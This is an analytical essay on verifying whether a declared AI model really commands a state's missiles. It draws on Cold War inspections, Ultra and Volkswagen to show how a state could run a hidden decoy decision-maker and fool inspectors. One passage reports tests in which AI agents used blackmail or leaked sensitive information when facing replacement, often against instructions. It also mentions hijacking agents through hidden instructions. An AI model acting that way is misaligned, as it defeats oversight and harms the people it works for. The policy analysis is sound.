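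A drill during an inspection resembles the laboratory test, since the generals know when to let the model decide. B's closest equivalent to a road test is to watch launchers on days when A doesn't know which movements B can see. B has less access than the Volkswagen testers did, because anyone could hire a car and measure its exhaust, but B can't take over A's missile command to test it. B would also have to compare each movement with the log.

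B would also have less leverage over A than American regulators had over Volkswagen, whose new cars they could keep off the market until it explained itself. B could threaten to leave the treaty, but leaving would end whatever restraint the treaty still imposed on A.

### Ultra and the false source

Ultra was the Allies' name for intelligence from enemy messages they decrypted during the Second World War, including many from Germany's Enigma cipher machines. British commanders could learn from Ultra when supply ships would leave Italy for North Africa. If British aircraft had repeatedly sunk those ships with no apparent way of finding them, the Germans might have changed their ciphers. The British therefore often sent a reconnaissance aircraft first and made sure the ships' crews saw it. The crews reported the sighting, which seemed to explain the attack that followed.

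The crews accurately reported that an aircraft had found the ships and that an attack came soon afterwards. They were wrong only about why the British had decided to attack. A's generals could likewise choose an action first and then have the staff send the verified model only those genuine reports that justified it.

To keep Ultra secret, the Allies' rules discouraged attacks that only a decrypted message could explain, so commanders sometimes had to wait for a reconnaissance flight that could explain the attack, or let the target go. A's generals would have to accept similar limits if they wanted every action to have a believable reason in the log.

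A false source can also be exposed by succeeding too often. If reconnaissance aircraft would normally find 30% of convoys, the chance that they find at least 12 out of 20 by luck is about 1 in 200. B could test A in a similar way, for instance by checking whether the reports reaching the model supported an alert more often than B would expect from the radar traffic it had observed.

The Germans investigated their losses several times, but they concluded that Enigma was secure and looked for other explanations, such as spies and radar. They couldn't easily calculate how often to expect British aircraft to find a convoy, because they didn't know how many were searching or where. B would know more about A's radar picture if some of the aircraft on it were B's own.

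Ultra also shows that a large group can keep a secret. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, and its outstations by early 1945, yet the public learned little about their work until the 1970s. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, did pass decrypts to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union was fighting Germany and had no reason to warn it. An informant from A's command might likewise go to a third state that preferred to keep the information to itself.

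### The fronts that nobody found

The three deceptions that failed each depended on people who knew enough to expose them, and each left physical evidence that the cheat couldn't control: an outbreak of disease, equipment that inspectors could photograph, or exhaust fumes. Official inspections found parts of the Iraqi programmes, but in all three cases inspectors needed outside information to understand what they were seeing.

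Known cases can't show how often fronts fail, because they leave out any that are still secret. If 20 states ran hidden programmes and outsiders discovered five, historians would have only those five to study. They might conclude that defectors and outside measurements work well, and count the other 15 states as compliant. The five cases would also make hidden programmes look shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lasting ones would still be secret. Ultra can be used for comparison only because people who took part in it eventually described it.

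The arms control record has the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification systems for nuclear treaties had "zero known major failures". That count excludes any failures that went undetected, and these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system that focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes involved were abandoned or discovered before they produced a weapon.

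A secret nuclear programme needs special materials and factories, so it usually becomes more likely to be found the longer it runs. A hidden decision-maker can operate for years while producing only what B could attribute to the verified model. B's chances of finding one are therefore probably worse than the nuclear record suggests.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three of the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depend on people. In a whistleblower programme, A would confidentially show its staff some of the claims it had made to B, since an engineer can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that A would find it harder to silence staff. B could encourage reports by accepting them anonymously or paying rewards. The programme would cover only violations of the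 agreement, to limit the loss of other secrets.

Interviews are meant to get information from people who don't intend to reveal any. People who agree on a lie may struggle to tell it consistently, as the smallpox researchers and their superiors did at Koltsovo. The paper suggests limiting the questions to a narrow, agreed range so that staff don't give away unrelated secrets. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but the paper advises against developing them because governments could abuse them.

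At A's headquarters, B would learn most from people who handle orders on their way to the crews. The staff who run the verified model might sincerely believe it makes the decisions. A communications technician is more likely to know about a second line, and a crew member could say where the last order came from and what the crew checked before obeying it.

National intelligence can work without A's cooperation, unlike the other two layers. B could recruit an officer, intercept messages or break into a computer. International inspectors often rely on such work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Washington Institute notes that UNSCOM could not gather its own intelligence and depended on what governments chose to share. B has its own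 intelligence services, but a third state that relied on an international inspectorate might have to trust B's word.

All three layers weaken when few people know the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state could restrict a violation to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Biopreparat allows a rough estimate of the effect. If it had employed 50,000 people throughout the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, the rate would be one decisive defection per 800,000 person-years. At that rate, a group of ten would go 80,000 years on average before such a defection.

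That figure is far too high for most purposes, because many of the staff knew little and few could travel abroad. If only 100 people could have revealed as much as Pasechnik did, the total falls to 1,600 person-years, and a group of ten would go 160 years on average before one of them defected. One defection is too few for a reliable estimate, and A's officers might be more or less loyal than Soviet scientists. Still, B would be unwise to wait for one of a handful of generals to defect.

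### Would an AI system report a violation?

A could involve even fewer people by giving their work to AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that AI "henchmen", which obey their government even when that breaks the law, would be less likely than people to report a violation. They would also have less reason to fear that another agent would report one, so they could share information more freely. Human conspirators usually have to keep secrets from one another, which slows their work and causes mistakes that investigators can find.

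Even agents that a state has built or chosen for their obedience, as this argument assumes, might be unreliable. The same article cites tests in which leading AI agents, often against direct instructions, used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals. It also lists ways for outsiders to hijack an agent, such as hiding instructions in the material it reads. A's second AI system might therefore give B's intelligence services an opportunity that a few disciplined officers would not.

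*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems used for engineering work so that they refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or never add it, but it would need people to do so, and they might tell others. The requirement seems better suited to large development projects than to A's command, because the generals could use a model from before the rule, and nobody would have to remove the behaviour.

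Even a willing AI informant would need a way to reach B and prove its story. The generals could run their system on computers with no outside connection. If a message did get out, B would have to consider whether A's enemies had forged it or the system had made a mistake.

### The right to watch from outside

National technical means are a state's own equipment for monitoring other states from a distance, such as satellites, radio receivers and earthquake sensors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, relied on these means, as did SALT II. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites all three agreements as cases in which states used their own intelligence to check compliance.

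The 1972 agreements banned each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, for example by blinding a satellite. They also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, such as covering a missile silo so the other side couldn't count it. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices to make monitoring easier.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interference and all seven bans on concealment were in treaties between two states, so A and B would have plenty of precedents for including both rules in theirs. The three also expect that states will keep doing some monitoring of AI themselves, for instance of power use and chips, and think a treaty among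 many states should protect it.

Both rules would help B watch A's launchers, and the ban on concealment might stop A from building a covered road between the generals' building and the headquarters. The rules would help B less in getting the kind of evidence that mattered most in the Biopreparat case, because non-interference clauses protect remote sensors, not spies. A could arrest an officer who talked to B without breaking either rule.

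A stricter ban on concealment could cover communications. SALT II prohibited each side from encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights if the encryption impeded verification. A similar rule for A's command would let B listen to the orders and find out who gave them. But no government is likely to accept such a rule, because B would also learn A's war plans as they took effect and might be able to send the crews false orders.

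Most agreements with such rules have ended. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40% of the 128 agreements it examines had no oversight. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A and B could copy the treaty's wording, but they would have to rebuild the habits of cooperation that went with it.

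### When inspection helps an attacker

The officers' communications are an example of the transparency-security tradeoff, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed. Lamberth and Scharre quote their argument that transparency can reassure one side that the other is complying but "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war. For an agreement to work, inspections have to reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

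Suppose ten lines connect A's commanders to the missile crews. B might be satisfied only if it could inspect all ten, since the commanders need just one to reach the crews. A might feel safe only if B knew about six at most, so that at least four would survive a surprise attack. The two states could then agree on every other part of the treaty and still have no way to verify it that both would accept.

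Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iraq. They think it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the consequences of openness, not because it still had weapons to hide. The fear was understandable, because UNSCOM wanted to know how the Special Republican Guard moved, communicated and stored things, and a foreign air force or a group planning a coup would have wanted the same information.

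States have accepted close inspection when it revealed little beyond the fact being checked. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a banned missile. They could do this without learning everything that went on inside the factory.

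The MX plan could hide the missiles' locations and still allow a count, but at A's headquarters B would have to inspect the same connections that A needs to keep secret. To confirm exclusivity, B has to know every person and every communication line that can reach the crews, and an attacker would need the same list to cut A's leaders off from their missiles. The list would also reveal who takes over when a commander dies and how long each step takes. A couldn't make this information harmless by moving everything after the inspection, because B would then have to inspect the new arrangement.

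Inspections can also cause trouble when they reveal nothing important. In 1994 Russian teams visited two American sites of the drug company Pfizer, in return for the visits to Russia. Kelly thought these visits were unlikely to compromise commercial interests, but Pfizer let the teams in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a proposed system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

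Those visits happened because the Soviet Union had demanded equal treatment. Mikhail Gorbachev asked for nothing in return when he made the first invitation, but Soviet officials soon wanted to inspect American sites and used what they saw there to make counter-accusations. In a mutual treaty, A would have a stronger claim to reciprocity than the Soviet Union had. If B asked for a complete map of A's command, it would have to be willing to share a map of its own.

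## What kind of agreement would still work if authority cannot be proved?

Neither state is likely to show its rival how its command is structured, so A and B may need an agreement that works without proof that the verified model makes the decisions. Arms control negotiators are used to such gaps in verification. The usual American standard requires verification to catch only breaches large enough to matter, and to catch them in time to respond.

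### How much doubt is tolerable

American officials worked out this standard while defending treaties with the Soviet Union to sceptics at home. The Nixon administration called it "adequate" verification, and the Carter administration used it to defend SALT II in 1979. Reagan's officials preferred the word "effective". In 1988 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, told senators that for the treaty banning a class of missiles, this meant the United States should be able to detect any violation that mattered militarily early enough to deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

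Experts can measure what a sensor detects, but a government has to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. As Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, rather than a finding from seismology, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

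Some of the doubt had a sound technical basis. A state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how well this worked depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test left. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of getting caught. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

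The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where checking compliance needed inspections. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. That was a major drawback, but each country could check the ban without entering the other's territory. A and B could likewise leave the authority claim out of their treaty and limit something else.

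Harack and colleagues ask a similar question about AI, which is how much a state should worry if a perfect verification system covers 80% of its rival's computers but not the other 20%. They answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. If B fears an enormous training project, the uncovered 20% may be too small to hold one, but it is far more than A needs to run a hidden decision-maker, if that is what B fears.

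B can't easily apply the American standard to authority itself, because even a tiny hidden decision-maker could make every important decision. But B can ask how much A could gain from a decoy before B responded. If that gain does not exceed the cost of running the decoy, A has no reason to run one, even if B cannot detect it.

### Limiting what B can see

B wanted control over A's decisions because of the actions that might follow, and B can see some of those actions by satellite. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting weapon features that rivals can observe and that are hard to change, such as size or payload, whatever software the weapons use. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones instead of trying to check which ones had AI. Several Cold War treaties took this approach and limited whole classes of missiles. Limiting only nuclear-armed missiles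 would have spared some conventional ones but been harder to verify.

A and B could agree to keep all missile launchers a fixed distance from the border. Suppose launchers travel at 30 kilometres an hour. B's satellites check the area every 6 hours, its analysts need 2 hours to study the images, and its forces need 10 hours to mobilise. B could therefore take up to 18 hours to respond to an advance, so the launchers have to stay at least 540 kilometres back. If clouds might hide one satellite pass, the distance rises to 720 kilometres. B wouldn't need to know who had sent a launcher across the line, and A couldn't excuse the breach by showing that the model had approved it.

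The rule should be simple, because Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The rule also has to survive accidents. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint. A and B might therefore agree in advance on what happens if a lone driver takes a wrong turn.

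This design has a serious weakness, because A's missiles can already reach B. The generals could fire them without moving a launcher, and B might not see the order to prepare. Lamberth and Scharre concede that a rival probably couldn't observe limits on AI's role in nuclear command, and that a software update can quickly change how a weapon behaves.

But a software update can't attach a warhead. If A and B stored their warheads away from their missiles, preparing an attack would take much longer, as it would have at the Thor sites, and would require vehicles that satellites might see. A would probably accept this only if it had other weapons that could survive a surprise attack, since the storage site would be an obvious target.

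With these limits in place, A would gain almost nothing on launcher movements by using a decoy. A decoy could still help A with actions that B can't see, such as computer attacks, if B relied on the model to prevent them.

### Covering every AI agent

The treaty could instead apply to more of A's AI. *Treaty-Following AI* describes three possible scopes and concentrates on the narrowest.

| Agents covered | What A could still use | Main cost |
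|---|---|---|
| The state's agents in certain roles | Agents in another department | Few agents to check, but an easy loophole |
| All the state's agents | Private agents, or people | B needs access to every department, including the intelligence services |
| All agents operating from the state's territory | Agents abroad, or people | The state has to control private companies' agents |

Private companies can't make treaties, so an agreement with the widest scope would need extra rules. The article suggests that states could pass laws requiring companies to use only compliant models. States could also accept responsibility for any breach by an agent on their territory, which goes further than ordinary international law, or run treaty-following agents to police the private ones.

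Wider coverage would help B most after it had discovered that another AI was involved. Suppose B learned that an AI agent at A's intelligence ministry was directing the launchers. Under a narrow treaty, A could reply that the agreement didn't cover this agent. Under a wider one, the agent's failure to follow the treaty would itself be a breach, and B wouldn't have to prove that the agent had replaced the verified model.

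B would do better with a clause that makes A responsible for the conduct of any AI system under its jurisdiction or control than with one that lists the covered systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes both. It suggests naming the covered models or individual agents as one remedy in case a sophisticated agent argues that the treaty binds states and not the agent itself. That wouldn't help B with a decoy, because A would leave its second system off the list.

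Even so, a broader promise doesn't help B see whether A is keeping it. B would also have many more agents to examine. If A's government ran 100,000 of them and one in 10,000 broke the treaty by mistake each year, the two states would have ten breaches a year to argue about, even though nobody had ordered them. Compliance would be a burden for A too, since a full legal analysis of every action could take too much computing. The article suggests that agents could save the detailed analysis for doubtful cases and reuse earlier reasoning.

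None of this would bind the officers with a telephone. A supporter could answer that officers without AI would be slower and less well informed, so A would gain less from relying on them. That answer is strong for a long campaign with thousands of targets but weak for a single decision to advance.

### Guarding the model together

B would worry less about tampering if A didn't control the verified model alone. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre mainly for checking records, but they think it could also run models. A third country or an international body would control the building, both states would monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. A's headquarters would send each order there and wait for a ruling.

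Inspectors could then check the model in the building where it ran, so its files would never have to leave. If A abandoned the treaty, it would also lose whatever computers it had placed on neutral ground. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could strengthen the commitment by gradually moving more of their computing to such sites, each matching the other.

But this deters only a state that needs those computers. If A's generals already use a second system at home, they can do without the verified model, and the crews can ignore a ruling made in a neutral country as easily as one made nearby. B would have strong evidence for the properties and identity claims but none for the authority claim.

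Consent locks could make A's launchers depend on the neutral site, but A would again have to worry about who could disable them. Harack and colleagues expect that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the site's computers to keep an attacker from stealing its secrets. With the locks in place, B could use that right to disable A's missiles. The host country could also seize the building, and Harack and colleagues know of no publicly available solution to some of the security problems. Using several host countries would reduce each host's power, but B could still wipe the computers.

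A is therefore unlikely to let its deterrent depend on the site, and unless it does, B learns little about who is in command. Joint control would work better for decisions that A could safely postpone, such as approving a large exercise near the border. Even modest joint projects can fail for political reasons. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to run a centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, but they never opened it.

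### Giving warning

A less ambitious treaty would leave A free to decide but require it to announce some of its decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988 when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

Daley considers a similar arrangement for AI between the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed office would compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. A large undeclared run would break the agreement, but both states could keep developing more capable models. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still useful because it makes surprises less damaging.

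A state with a clear lead may see little benefit in warning its rival. Daley accepts this, and thinks the bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A warning would also come too late if inspectors discovered a training run only after the developers had finished and copied the model. Daley therefore proposes monitoring training while it is under way, allowing rapid challenges, and agreeing in advance on penalties such as closer inspection or reduced access to markets.

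A and B could promise 24 hours' notice before either moved more than ten launchers. A decoy would have no purpose under this rule, because A would never have claimed that a model was in charge. A might instead fail to announce the one movement that mattered. Harack and colleagues point out that states have not reported consistently during major health emergencies, even though international rules require them to. B could compare A's notices with its own satellite images, and an unannounced movement would be a breach no matter who or what had ordered it. But an announced movement could still be the start of an attack. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia described the movement of its troops into Belarus as an exercise.

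Even a limited exchange of information can lead to demands for more. Daley describes a cycle in which a state holds back data for fear of spying, its rival becomes more doubtful, and the rival's domestic critics use that doubt to demand greater access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis may not break the cycle, because a rival could store harmless-looking records and learn more from them later with better AI. Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but Daley thinks AI allows less time.

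### Would large computing projects be easier?

Some of these difficulties come from trying to regulate a command. Rules for data centres are easier to verify, partly because states can add more checks on hardware until they have the certainty they want. Harack and colleagues note that oversight of people can't be expanded in the same way. Lamberth and Scharre add that limits on large-scale computing can work even if some chips go undetected, because a prohibited project would need a great many.

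*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which aims to prevent AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, shows what such rules might look like. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require states to report those above 10^22 in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be at a declared site supervised by a new international agency. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so a state would struggle to train a very large model at a small undeclared site.

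Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. If the generals' second system used exactly 16 H100s, it would fall just outside the draft's rule on declared sites. The thresholds would also need regular revision. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. The draft would let the agency's head make an immediate 30-day change to a threshold if waiting posed a security risk.

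Rules on large projects are therefore the more realistic choice if B's main fear is that A will develop much more powerful AI. They can't replace a check on A's missile command, because the generals could keep using the models they already have.

### When partial checks mislead

A partial check can do harm if the inspecting state relaxes more than the evidence justifies. UN inspectors in Iraq nearly made this mistake in 1995, shortly before a defection exposed how much they had missed. B could make it after ten years of clean inspections at A's headquarters.

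Suppose B then sends half its forces home. A surprise advance that would once have gained A 10 points might now gain it 40. With a penalty of 30 and a running cost of 2, B's chance of detecting the decoy would have to rise from 20% to about 54% to deter A. B's confidence in the inspections has made a decoy more valuable to A, although the inspections are no better at finding one.

This is a good reason not to rely on checks that don't cover the authority claim, but it isn't a reason to reject every incomplete check. Daley warns that opponents can present any imaginable evasion as proof that a whole agreement is unverifiable. If the 1963 negotiators had insisted on all or nothing, they might have left atmospheric tests unrestricted too. B can limit the danger by making only the concessions that the evidence justifies. For example, it could withdraw forces in return for a launcher pullback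 it can observe, but not in return for a clean report on the model.

### What B would still have to prove

The designs differ greatly in how much they ask of B's inspectors.

| Agreement | Properties claim | Identity claim | Authority claim | What else B needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on visible actions or forces | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | That it would see a breach in time |
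| All of A's AI agents | Needed for every agent | Needed for every agent | Needed only to rule out people | That A has no undeclared agents |
| Joint or neutral control | Needed, but easier to check | Needed, but easier to check | Needed | That nobody can seize or misuse the site |
| Advance warning | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | That A announces everything it should |

Covering all of A's agents would require B to prove the most, and joint control would make the authority claim no easier to prove. The other two designs don't depend on that claim, and they work well together. A and B could keep their launchers 720 kilometres from the border, store some warheads separately, and give a day's notice of large movements. The notice would make B less likely to mistake an ordinary exercise for an attack, and the distance would give B time to respond if A broke the agreement.

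A could still let the verified model veto its orders. The veto might prevent a reckless decision, especially if A's government sincerely wanted to be restrained. But B would plan its defences as if the model had no authority, so a decoy would gain A very little. Because of this caution, both states would keep forces that they could have stood down if they had been able to trust the model.
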